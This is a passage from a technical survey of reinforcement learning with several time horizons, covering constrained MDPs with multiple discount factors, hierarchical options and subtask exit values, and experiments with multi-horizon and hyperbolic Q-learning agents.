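The second policy is the best one that never randomises, and the third is the best stationary one. Always playing is the only stationary policy that meets the constraint and never randomises. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* considers only stationary policies that never randomise, for agents with limited resources and several discount factors, because this makes the computation feasible. In this example, an agent restricted to such policies would earn no points from work.

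Feinberg and Shwartz give a method for approximately solving the general problem. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for finding the policy that minimises one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different discount factor, within a limit.

The minimum doesn't protect play for long. It applies to the total as judged from day 0, so the agent meets it within the first two days and works every day after that. Play on day 100 would add almost nothing to the total, even if the agent were certain to play that day.

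An agent may also have to reach a target for every goal rather than maximise any of them. Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013) found in *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* that such an agent may need both memory and randomness, but that it can do without memory after a certain number of steps. If the discount factors also depend on which states the agent visits, it may need unlimited memory.

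### Plans that never settle

The takeover depends on each goal having a constant discount factor. A counterexample by Carmon shows that it isn't enough for one goal's weights always to be larger than another's and to fall more slowly. In it, an agent can either stay where it is, which earns six points per step for goal 1, or spend a step moving to a place that earns eight points per step for goal 1 and a hundred for goal 2. Goal 1's weight at step n is the average of 0.75ⁿ and 0.25ⁿ, and goal 2's weight is 0.25ⁿ.

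With a discount factor of 0.75, staying and moving are both worth exactly 24 points to goal 1. Only the 0.25ⁿ part of its weight favours staying, and this preference fades as quickly as goal 2's weight does. Goal 2 gains much more from moving than goal 1 loses, so the agent should move at every step, even though goal 1 has the larger weight at every step after the first.

Carmon and Shwartz's theorem doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting. It covers some curves whose discount rate falls over time, but only if the curve eventually behaves like a single exponential, which a hyperbolic curve never does. Jackson and Yariv found that the curve 1/(1+t) is the average of exponential curves with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is no largest factor below 1, so there is no most patient goal that would eventually dominate the plan. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a hyperbolic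 agent's best plan will become stationary, although it still might.

Carmon and Shwartz prove that some agents' best plans never become stationary. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step round trip that pays 3 points at the start and a four-step one that pays 4. Points earned at step n have weight 0.45ⁿ, or twice that when n is a multiple of six. Always taking the short trip is worth 6.79 points, and always taking the long one is worth 8.17. The agent can get 8.19 by taking the long trip when n is a multiple of six and the short trip otherwise. The pattern of weights repeats every six steps, so no stationary policy becomes best later, even though the weights fall at every step.

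A plan may also never settle if there are infinitely many states. Mistakes on the patient goal can then be arbitrarily small, so there may be no smallest mistake to put in the formula. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) finds the same limitation for agents that have one discount factor but also account for risk. These agents always have a best plan that eventually becomes stationary if there are finitely many states, but may not have one if there are infinitely many.

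*A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, by Krass, Filar and Sinha, found that there may be no best plan if the long-horizon goal is a long-run average with no discounting. Suppose the agent that works or plays counts work only by its average per day over an unlimited future. Another day of play doesn't change this average, so it is always worth playing for one more day before starting work. Playing for d days and then working for good is worth 1.3 − 0.5ᵈ points, which keeps rising with d. But if the agent never starts work, it gets only 1 point. So there is no best day to start work, though any sufficiently late day is nearly optimal.

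In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz recommend giving the long-horizon goal a discount factor close to 1 instead of using an average. If work has a discount factor of 0.999, and its total is multiplied by 0.001 to keep the scale the same, the agent again has a best plan, which is to play for 11 days and then work forever.

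## Subtasks that end before the main task does

An agent with one goal and one discount factor can still have several time horizons if it divides its task into subtasks. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent learns subtasks, such as leaving a room or docking with a charger, and also learns which subtask to do next. Each subtask has its own objective, which usually includes only the rewards received before the subtask ends. Because the main task continues after that, the best action for the subtask can be the wrong one for the main task.

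Designers divide tasks because long ones are slow to learn. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains that information about a reward has to pass back along the whole path that led to it, so learning takes longer when the path is longer.

### Options, managers and workers

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a course of action that can last for many steps. An option has three parts:

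- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

For example, a robot might be able to start a docking option whenever its charger is in sight. The option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

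If an option lasts k steps, the agent discounts the rewards along the way as usual and multiplies everything that comes afterwards by γᵏ:

value of the option = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of the state in which the option ends. With γ = 0.99, the agent multiplies V(s′) by 0.904 if the option lasts 10 steps and by 0.366 if it lasts 100. The agent can therefore compare long and short options without changing its discount factor. A decision process is semi-Markov if its choices can take different lengths of time.

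Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with the goal in one of the hallways. When the planner considered only single moves, two rounds of calculation gave accurate values only for the cells within two moves of the goal. When it used options that led from anywhere in a room to one of the hallways, two rounds were enough for every cell. The example favours options because some of them ended at the goal.

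Other designs split the agent into two policies, a manager and a worker. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) analyses a version in which the manager picks a goal every T steps, the worker chooses an action at every step, and each has its own discount factor. A manager with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of about 100 steps, or ten of its own decisions if T is 10. A worker with a discount factor of 0.9 has a horizon of about 10 steps. Designers can also write a separate reward for each level. An agent without levels can also learn values for several discount factors at once.

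### How a subtask gets a shorter horizon

The objective of a subtask usually has this form:

subtask's return = discounted rewards until the subtask ends + discounted exit value

The exit value is a score for the state in which the subtask ends, and it is the only part of the objective that can reflect what happens afterward. If it equals the state's true value for the main task, the subtask has the same horizon as the main task. If it is the same for every exit, the subtask's objective doesn't favor an exit that leads to a large later reward over one that leads to none.

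Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods based on options often use the upper level's value as the exit value, while workers that learn to reach goals often get an exit value of zero. They also point out that a subtask's chance of continuing acts like a discount factor, so a subtask with a 10% chance of ending at each step has a horizon of about 10 steps, even if the main task has a discount factor of 0.999.

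The first section used a constant risk of breakdown in the same way, but a breakdown ends all future rewards. When a subtask ends, the agent continues to collect or lose rewards that the subtask's objective left out.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each step it takes. It can reach the customer in 4 steps at full speed or 5 at normal speed, but driving at full speed drains the battery and adds 3 steps at the dock afterwards. If the subtask ends at the customer's door, full speed scores better because it takes one step fewer. Over the whole task, however, full speed takes 7 steps and normal speed takes 5. The robot delivers the parcel either way, so the subtask and the main task conflict only over how fast it should drive.

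### Leaving by the nearest door

Dietterich's MAXQ method gives the clearest example of this loss. The programmer supplies a hierarchy of subtasks, each with a rule for when it ends and an exit value for each state where it can end. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask.

In the example, a robot has to get from the left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room, and every move costs 1 point. The wall between the rooms has two doors. The goal is 2 moves from the far side of the upper door and 6 moves from the far side of the lower one. The programmer defines a subtask that ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room, and gives both doors an exit value of zero. The robot therefore leaves by the nearest door. If it starts 1 move from the lower exit and 3 moves from the upper one, it makes the wrong choice:

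| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Dietterich uses the example to distinguish two kinds of optimality. A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if it earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. It is **recursively optimal** if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask's own objective, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Leaving by the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. MAXQ's learning algorithm guarantees only recursive optimality.

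The programmer could solve the problem by setting the exit values to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. The robot would then use the lower door only if that door were more than 4 moves nearer. But to set these values, the programmer has to know how long the rest of the task will take, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn. Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin proposed guessing the values, solving all the subtasks, using the solution to correct the guesses, and repeating. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole task without a hierarchy.

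A badly chosen ending can also stop the agent from finishing at all. Suppose the robot can move back towards the left-hand room, and the programmer defines the right-hand subtask as ending when the robot reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. It then leaves the left-hand room by the nearest door and repeats this forever, even though it succeeds at every subtask. The programmer can fix this by counting only the goal as a success in the right-hand room.

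### Why designers accept the loss

A subtask that ignores what comes next can be reused in many tasks. If the robot's subtask for leaving the room had exit values of −2 and −6, the programmer would have to change them whenever the goal moved. With equal exit values, the subtask works for any goal outside the room, although the robot doesn't always take the shortest route. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi uses one navigation subtask to both fetch and deliver passengers.

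The subtask can also leave out information. A robot that only has to leave a room can ignore what it is carrying. If the exit values depended on the cargo, the robot would have to learn a separate way out for each kind of cargo. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than a method without a hierarchy when its subtasks ignored irrelevant information.

The loss is small if every exit leaves the agent in much the same position, but it can be very large if one exit leads to something irreversible, such as a robot pushing away a block it will need later. Without discounting, if a subtask gives all its exits the same value, the loss can't exceed the difference between their true values, because the agent still takes the best route to an exit. In the room example, that difference is 4 moves.

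### Subtasks that respect the main reward

The robot's exit subtask at least included the penalty for each move. Many subtasks leave out the main task's reward and reward the agent only for reaching a certain place as quickly as possible. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested how such subtasks affect planning in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The first environment is a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. It loses 1 point for each step it takes in a region between the start and the hallway, and other steps carry no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route goes around the region and has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843.

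The hallway is a natural subgoal because every route to the goal passes through it. A subtask that rewards only reaching it quickly produces an option that goes straight through the penalty region. Even one step in that region makes a route's return negative, because the penalty comes before the goal's reward and is discounted less, so the agent would do better to stay where it started.

A reward-respecting subtask counts the main reward along the way and uses this exit value:

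z(s) = v(s) + (w′ − w) × x(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the main task. The feature x(s) describes what the subtask is meant to achieve, and in this example it is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. This feature has weight w in the current estimate, and w′ is a more optimistic weight. The last term is therefore a bonus for ending the subtask in the hallway.

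The bonus is necessary because a subtask with only the exit value v(s) would repeat the main task, and the agent would learn nothing new from it. With w′ set to 1, the agent learned to go around the penalty region to the hallway, a route worth 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895 under the subtask's objective. From cells close to the goal, the option takes the agent directly to the goal instead of to the hallway.

Sutton and colleagues had the agent move at random for 50,000 steps to learn what each single move and each option would lead to. The agent then planned with this knowledge, and they counted the look-ahead calculations it needed. Adding the reward-respecting option let the agent plan with far fewer calculations than it needed with single moves alone, while adding the shortest-path option increased the number.

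The shortest-path option may have slowed planning because it adds a fifth calculation to the four that the planner already makes for each cell, and because it is rarely part of a good route. The reward-respecting option also added a fifth calculation, but it saved more computation than it added. In every case the planner eventually found the best policy, because it could still choose single moves, so the shortest-path option increased computing time without reducing reward. An agent that could leave the room only by using that option would have lost reward as well.

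Too large a bonus for finishing a subtask can undo the benefit of counting the main reward. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of a 1-point bonus by about 0.01 points, so a long detour loses less reward than a single penalty. With a 100-point bonus, each step of delay loses about 1 point, as much as a step in the penalty region. When Sutton and colleagues set the bonus w′ to 100, the option went straight through the region again, and with w′ at 10 its behaviour was in between.

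Dietterich remarks that a subtask with only one exit avoids the problem of exit values. This is true without discounting, because every route then gets the same score for the exit. With discounting, however, the exit's value determines how much reward the agent should give up to reach it sooner.

Sutton and colleagues then tried a grid of four rooms in which a third of moves went in the wrong direction. They compared four ways of creating options:

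- Reward-respecting options made planning fastest, followed by shortest-path options.
- Eigenoptions, which an algorithm derives from the layout of the environment without using the main reward, came third.
- Options from a method called option-critic came last, even though that method uses only the main reward. It had learned little about parts of the grid that it rarely visited.

Planning with single moves started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all four. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this final difference matters, because they compared the planner's own estimates, some of which were higher than any policy could achieve.

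These experiments show the benefit clearly, but they used small grids where a person had picked the hallways as subgoals. Choosing useful features is much harder when the layout of the environment isn't known in advance.

### Finishing an option or dropping it

Finishing even a well-designed option can be a mistake. In the basic theory, an agent follows an option until it ends. In their 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues proved that the agent can do better by comparing the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at every step, and dropping the option if choosing again is worth more.

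The proof starts with an agent that finishes every option, and changes its behaviour a little at a time:

1. Let the agent drop an option once, in a state where choosing again is worth more, and finish every option after that. This can't lower its return from any starting state.
2. Let it do the same during the next option, and then the next. No replacement lowers the return.
3. In the limit, the agent drops an option whenever choosing again looks better. Its return is at least as high as before from every state, and strictly higher from any state where it has some chance of dropping an option.

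In one simulation, an agent had to cross a flat area using seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it finished every option, but only 474 when it dropped options early and cut the corners. The best possible route took 425 steps, so the agent saved almost three quarters of the steps it could have, without learning any new movements.

In another simulation, the agent had to move a weight from position 0 to position 2. One option brought the weight to rest at position 1, and another took it on to position 2. When the agent had to finish the first option, it stopped halfway and needed more than 200 steps in total. When it could switch options while the weight was still moving, it needed 121.

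Sutton and colleagues describe this as an improvement that takes little extra computation, because the agent has already calculated the values it compares. It is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can do badly by making a new plan at every step. The agent choosing between work and play does badly because it weighs the same future days differently each time it plans. Here the agent uses one discount factor throughout, so if it changes its mind later, it does so because it has found a better opportunity by the same standard.

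### Two losses from finishing every subtask

Liu and Jing separate two losses that arise when an agent always finishes its subtasks. **Execution loss** comes from finishing every subtask when the agent is in use. **Policy loss** comes from having trained the manager on the assumption that the agent would finish them. Letting the agent drop subtasks only after training therefore recovers only part of the total loss.

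The example is a corridor that runs around a large obstacle. The agent can go either way to the goal and loses 1 point per step. The manager always picks subgoals exactly 5 steps away. On each side, one cell has a 50% chance of carrying the agent further along the corridor.

On the left, the jump can take the agent just past its subgoal. An agent that has to finish the subtask walks back to the subgoal and needs 12 steps in total, the same as without the jump. An agent that can choose again carries on and needs 10, so it averages 11.

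On the right, the jump carries the agent along the whole length of the corridor. An agent that has to finish its subtask again walks back to the subgoal, so it needs 14 steps. An agent that can choose at every step takes 1 step to reach the special cell. If the jump doesn't happen, it steps away and back to try again, which adds 2 steps on average. After the jump it needs 5 more steps, for an average total of 8.

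| How the manager was trained | Finishes every subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| To finish every subtask | 12 steps | 11 steps |
| To choose again at every step | 14 steps | 8 steps |

The execution loss is 1 step and the policy loss is 3. A manager that must always finish its subtasks has no reason to choose the right-hand side, so it never learns to use the better jump. The worst result comes from training a manager to choose freely and then making it finish every subtask.

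Liu and Jing prove that, in any two-level hierarchy where the manager's policy is optimal for the way it was trained, choosing a subtask again at every step does at least as well as finishing every subtask. With more levels, this guarantee can fail because a middle level may pursue a different reward from the top level's. It still holds if the top level could itself choose every subtask available to the levels below.

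In their main experiments, agents trained with option-critic had to cross a grid of four rooms. In one version, a move could slip to a neighbouring cell. In the other, it could also send the agent to a random cell. This table shows the average number of steps when the chance of such an event was one third:

| Random event | Options | Finishes every option | Chooses again at every step | Also trained to choose again |
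|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Random cell | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Random cell | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Changing only how the agents used their options saved 14% to 20% of the steps, and changing the training saved a further 28% to 61%. The 61% figure is the least reliable because the ten agents behind the average of 41.8 steps varied widely (standard deviation 35), so a few poorly trained ones may account for much of the difference. The other rows show smaller gains but a more consistent pattern. These savings don't exactly measure the two losses in the theorem, because the agents also learned different options.

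Simulated robots benefited most from choosing again at every step when their surroundings were unpredictable. In a randomised environment, this raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 49% to 72%. In three other robot tasks, the gain was only 2 to 3 percentage points. A different method, tested on a running robot, gained 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, but both gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

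Liu and Jing also tried letting agents choose their subtask again at every step from the start of training. These agents learned much less well because the manager kept interrupting subtasks before they ended. The actions that followed belonged to other subtasks and taught the agent little about the one it had dropped. In most of the tests, the best method made the agent finish each subtask while it gathered experience, but trained the manager as if it could choose again at every step. After training, the agent could choose freely.

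### When both levels learn at once

So far, we have assumed that the manager can predict what its subtasks will do. If the manager and the worker learn at the same time, each keeps changing the environment that the other learns in. The manager may learn that a certain goal leads to the next room, but that goal may stop working when the worker's behaviour changes. Meanwhile, the worker trains on goals that the manager may soon stop choosing.

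Manenti and Iannelli describe this as two linked decision processes. The worker's policy affects where the manager ends up after T steps, and the manager's policy affects which goal the worker gets next. They prove that both levels' value estimates stay finite and converge, under conditions that include bounded rewards and a finite number of states, actions and goals. The two levels learn at different speeds, so that the slower one stays almost fixed while the faster one learns.

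Learning ends at an equilibrium, where neither level could increase its own reward by changing its behavior alone. This result may not be best for the main task. In the room example, a worker that values all exits equally would still leave by the nearest door, and the manager could only adapt to that choice. The levels no longer destabilize each other's learning after convergence, but any difference between their objectives remains.

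In this version, the worker's objective continues after a subtask ends and the manager picks a new goal. The worker tracks the current goal and how long ago the manager chose it, and its discount factor determines how much weight it gives later goals. A worker with a high discount factor could therefore finish one goal in a good position for the next. However, it still judges later goals by its own reward.

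Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, try to make learning more stable by having the manager prefer subgoals that the worker reaches reliably. They compare a narrow doorway, which the worker gets through only some of the time, with a nearby junction that it nearly always reaches. The manager can plan more accurately from the junction.

The method trains a neural network to predict where the worker will be when the manager next makes a decision. The manager receives a larger penalty for choosing a subgoal when these predictions are more spread out. The penalty enters as a difference between successive decisions, so the intermediate terms cancel over a whole episode. It is meant to guide the manager's learning without changing which policy is best.

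They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, with five training runs for each task. HIRO and HRAC are two earlier methods with a manager and a worker:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37% | 6% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Find a way through a maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |

Reliable subgoals clearly improved performance only in crossing the gap, where one bad push can make the task impossible. They made no real difference in the maze, where mistakes are easier to correct.

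Srivastava and Jerath also varied how often the manager chose a subgoal in the maze. An interval of 10 steps worked best, and 20 steps gave similar results. With 50 steps or more, learning became unstable. A longer interval lets the manager plan in larger stages, but gives the worker more time to drift from the subgoal, which makes the start of the next stage harder to predict.

### Subgoals that the worker can't reach

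Many failures in hierarchical agents that look like conflicts between horizons may happen simply because the worker can't do what the manager asks. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robot arms that follow written instructions. A planner generates a series of images showing how the scene should look at each stage, and a controller moves the arm to match them. The planner initially learns from demonstrations, often by people, so it may generate scenes that a skilled operator could produce but the controller can't.

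To reduce the mismatch between the planner and controller, Grislain and colleagues run the two together, keep the attempts that succeed and train both on them. The planner learns to propose scenes that the controller has reached, and the controller learns to follow the planner's own plans. They measure the mismatch by the average distance between the planned images and what the camera sees after the controller has tried to reach them. They report that the planner's subgoals became easier to reach, and that a small system trained this way outperformed a model twice its size.

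This measure wouldn't detect the conflict in Dietterich's example. The manager tells the robot to leave the room, and the robot leaves the room. It could have used either door, and it chose the wrong one because its objective ended there. The failures covered in this section call for different remedies:

| Problem | What an observer would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The worker lacks the skill | It misses the subgoal however long it has | Train the worker or choose easier subgoals |
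| The worker is unreliable | It reaches the subgoal on some attempts | Choose more predictable subgoals |
| The interval is too short | It is still on its way when the manager chooses again | Allow more time or choose nearer subgoals |
| The horizons conflict | It reaches the subgoal in a way that harms the main task | Change the exit value or the worker's discount factor |

An experimenter can test for a horizon conflict by changing the exit values while keeping the worker's skills and the available time the same. If the robot switches doors when the exit values change from zero to −2 and −6, it was already able to take the better route. If a robot arm still can't grasp a cup when the exit value is correct, a longer horizon won't help.

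## Experiments with learning agents that use several horizons

A single agent can have several time horizons without being split into a manager and a worker. It can learn what each action is worth at many discount factors at once, then combine the estimates to choose what to do. Researchers have tested such agents mostly in simulated games, where every estimate concerns the same reward. Several recent experiments build on *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019).

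### One network with ten horizons

Fedus and colleagues wanted an agent to discount hyperbolically while using Q-learning, a standard method built for exponential discounting. An action's Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. After each step, Q-learning corrects its estimate using the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next state. This works only if γ is the same at every delay, and in hyperbolic discounting it changes with the delay.

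The solution uses the identity behind Jackson and Yariv's finding that evenly spread discount factors average out to a hyperbolic curve:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t)

A Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, so a policy's hyperbolic Q-value is the average of its exponential Q-values over all discount factors.

A network can't learn infinitely many Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues used ten discount factors. The network builds one shared description of the game screen and has a small separate output for each discount factor. To choose an action, the agent weights each output by the share of the range from 0 to 1 that its discount factor represents, adds the weighted values for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

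An example from Samiei and colleagues shows how this can settle a disagreement. The agent can go left and gain 10 points, or go right and get nothing at first, then gain 50 points, then lose 50.

| Discount factor γ | Left | Right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| Average over all γ from 0 to 1 | 10 | 8.3 | Left |

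The short horizon discounts the 50 points to almost nothing, and the long one barely discounts the loss. The average is higher for left, although right is better for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

Averaging also gives more influence to larger outputs, which usually have longer horizons. In a second example, the right-hand branch gives a reward of 200 points after four steps. With γ = 0.2, left is better by about 10 points, but with γ = 0.9, right is better by 121, so right has the higher average.

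The identity holds only if all the Q-values describe the same policy. Standard Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy for each discount factor, and these policies may differ. When they do, the weighted sum can combine outcomes that no single policy would produce together.

### Why the Atari scores improved

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path 1 takes 1 step and gives 1 point, path 2 takes 4 steps and gives 2, path 3 takes 9 steps and gives 3, and so on. At each step the agent has a constant but unknown risk of dying, which makes hyperbolic discounting appropriate.

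The best path in Pathworld depends on the horizon. Path 2 is best for γ = 0.9, path 4 for γ = 0.975, and path 7, if there is one, for γ = 0.99. The hyperbolic agent predicted the paths' values far more accurately than any agent with a single discount factor, with a mean squared error of 0.002 against at least 0.566. But an agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path, so the hyperbolic agent's more accurate predictions didn't lead to a better choice. Pathworld involves only one decision, so it can't show whether an agent would break its plan.

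The larger test used Atari 2600 video games. Fedus and colleagues added the ten outputs to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and the hyperbolic version scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games. They then trained a version that learned all ten outputs but chose its actions using only the largest discount factor, and it did nearly as well.

So the gain came mostly from better learning. Predicting rewards over several horizons seems to give the network a more useful description of the game, even when the agent acts on only one horizon. Across the 60 games with published scores, the version that acted on one horizon beat Rainbow in 39, did worse in 18 and tied in 3. It scored about 65,000 in *Seaquest*, compared with about 11,800 for Rainbow, but only about 900 in *Private Eye*, compared with about 21,600. These scores come from only three training runs per game.

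The horizons may also have competed during training. Rainbow trains most often on the experiences with the largest prediction errors, and the new agent chose these by averaging its errors over all ten outputs. This method lowered scores in four of the ten games where Fedus and colleagues examined it. Early results were better when the agent used only the errors for the largest discount factor.

Fedus and colleagues don't report how often the outputs favoured different actions in the Atari games. They point out that the best policy is the same for every discount factor if one path serves both short-term and long-term aims. If most of the games are like this, it matters little how the agent combines its outputs.

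### Policies that depend on the time

The 2019 agent chooses its action from the current state alone and applies the hyperbolic curve afresh at every step. It is therefore a naive agent, which can abandon its own plans. Schultheis and colleagues object that its policy can't represent preferences that change over time. The best action can depend on how much time has passed, as it does for the agent that works or plays, so a stationary policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

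In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) therefore describe two methods that have the agent track elapsed time. The first learns a single set of values, with a discount factor that changes at each step. For the curve 1/(1+t), the factor is 1/2 for the first step of delay and 10/11 for the tenth. The second method keeps the ten outputs but changes their weights over time. It uses Millner and Heal's formula for combining goals consistently, which multiplies each output's weight by that output's discount factor at every step. Either method makes the agent resolute, meaning that it keeps to its original plan.

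In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, Ko and Huh (2026) avoid step-by-step value updates and report that their method stayed stable on hyperbolic problems where some existing methods diverged.

### Six targets on a grid

Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the effect of discounting with a grid on which the agent can move only up or right. Six targets lie along the diagonal, and reaching one ends the episode. Target 1 takes 2 moves, target 2 takes 4, and so on up to 12. All the targets except target 4 have two equally likely payoffs. The table shows the best target for agents with different attitudes to risk:

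| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 (70 or 0 points) | Target 1 (40 or 0) |
| Averse | Target 3 (40 or 10) | Target 5 (70 or 20) |
| Strongly averse | Target 4 (20 for certain) | Target 6 (40 or 30) |

The six plans come from combining three attitudes to risk with two discount curves, so the time horizon explains only part of the variation. An agent with the hyperbolic curve is less patient about the first few steps than one with the exponential curve, and more patient about later ones. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes a nearer gamble, while the cautious agents wait longer for a safer payoff.

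The values in the table are exact calculations of the best plan at the start, without learning. A naive agent wouldn't always follow that plan. If the strongly cautious hyperbolic agent sets out for target 6 and plans again after six moves, the certain 20 points at target 4 are then worth 10 to it and target 6 only about 5.4. A naive agent therefore switches to target 4, while a resolute agent continues to target 6.

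### An investor with two purchases

In another experiment, Moghimi and colleagues trained an agent to invest money and decide when to spend it. The agent starts with 100 units of wealth. Halfway through the 30 periods, it can spend 100 units on a purchase that brings 1,000 points, and at the end it can spend 150 units on a purchase that brings 2,000 points. Buying early leaves less money to grow for the later purchase, so the two purchases can require different actions.

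| Discounting | Makes the early purchase | Makes the late purchase | Average points, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 28% | 70% | 1,670 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+0.05t) | 44% | 59% | 1,612 |

The hyperbolic agent buys early more often because it gives the late purchase less weight relative to the early one. Moghimi and colleagues present this as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture. But the agent can earn points on only two dates, so an exponential agent with γ of about 0.976 would weigh them the same way. The hyperbolic agent also keeps its original weights throughout an episode, so its ranking of the two dates never reverses.

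### How much the clock adds

For the Atari test, Moghimi and colleagues used the ten-output method without any aversion to risk. They trained each agent three times on each of 50 games, leaving out five that are especially hard. The table shows how the new agent compared with four others:

| Compared with | Games in which the new agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 method | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
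| The 2019 method with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten outputs, acting only on the largest discount factor | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One output, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of the changing weights because both agents can see the time. The mean gain was 39.9% when the older method had no clock and 15.7% when it had one. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from seeing the time, which can help an agent learn whatever its objective is. The agents in the last two rows also had no clock.

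The remaining gain came from how the agent combined its outputs. This doesn't show that the agent pursued the hyperbolic objective better, because Moghimi and colleagues compare total game scores, which count late points in full. The changing weights favour longer horizons as a game goes on. With the published settings, the output with the longest horizon has about 1% of the weight at the start, 7% after 100 steps and 46% after 1,000. In the 2019 method, its weight stays at about 1%, while the output that counts only the immediate reward keeps a third.

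An agent that shifts towards longer horizons may score higher just because the scoring doesn't discount late points. To test the objective itself, an experimenter would have to compare the agents' rewards using the hyperbolic weights from the start of each game. Moghimi and colleagues also don't report how often the highest-valued next action differed between horizons.

### Learning which horizon to use

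An agent can learn the weights instead of having them fixed in advance. Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns a separate set of values for each of ten discount factors, with horizons from 2 steps to unlimited. A small network called a gate weights these sets according to the current state. The gate learns to make the combined value predict the total undiscounted reward, so all the horizons serve one objective.

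They tested the agent on three grid tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each:

| Task | Main rewards | Best single horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 point each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reaching a goal | 40 points, with small penalties for touching lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | 36 points that disappear after a time limit, and eight items worth 0.5 each | About 128 steps |

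No single horizon was best for all three tasks. Over ten training runs, the agent with several horizons earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, about as many as an agent using the best single discount factor for each task, but nobody had to find that discount factor first. The score was total reward throughout, so none of the benefit came from a better objective.

The gate often weighted the discount factors poorly in the four rooms. In five runs it gave most weight to ones that do worse on their own. The agent still collected the 36-point reward in every run, sometimes with a discount factor that failed when used alone, but it collected the smaller items less reliably afterwards. Samiei and colleagues suggest it may have run out of time.

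The gate provably finds the best horizon under certain conditions, one of which is that that horizon's values have the smallest prediction error. This condition can fail far from a reward. Suppose the agent is ten steps from a single one-point reward and moves one step closer. The undiscounted prediction error is about 0.002 for γ = 0.5 and 0.009 for γ = 0.99. The short-horizon estimate has the smaller error because it is almost zero both before and after the step, but it is less useful for deciding where to go.

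In *Q(γ_H)*, Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026) use the agent's confidence to set the weight of each horizon. If one action looks much better than the others, the agent gives more weight to long horizons. If the actions look similar, it relies more on short horizons, which are easier to learn early in training.

They compared this agent with four standard methods on eight simple tasks, giving each standard method its best fixed discount factor and averaging the results over training. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent needed 6.0% fewer steps than the best standard method. This gain came from faster learning, since by the end the agent took 136 steps, the same as ordinary Q-learning. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, it needed 2.1% fewer steps than the best standard method. It started more slowly but finished with about 11%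 fewer. On each of the other six tasks, at least one standard method did better.

Albelaihi and Altahhan also measure disagreement between the horizons as the gap between an action's highest and lowest values across them. The gap grew during training, but this doesn't show that the highest-valued action differed between horizons. For the farm robot that can harvest or invest, investing is worth 5.1 points at γ = 0.8 and 34.3 at γ = 0.95, and it is the better choice at both. At γ = 0.7, investing is worth 2.3 points, which is much closer to 5.1, but harvesting is better.

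### Inferring one goal from several experts

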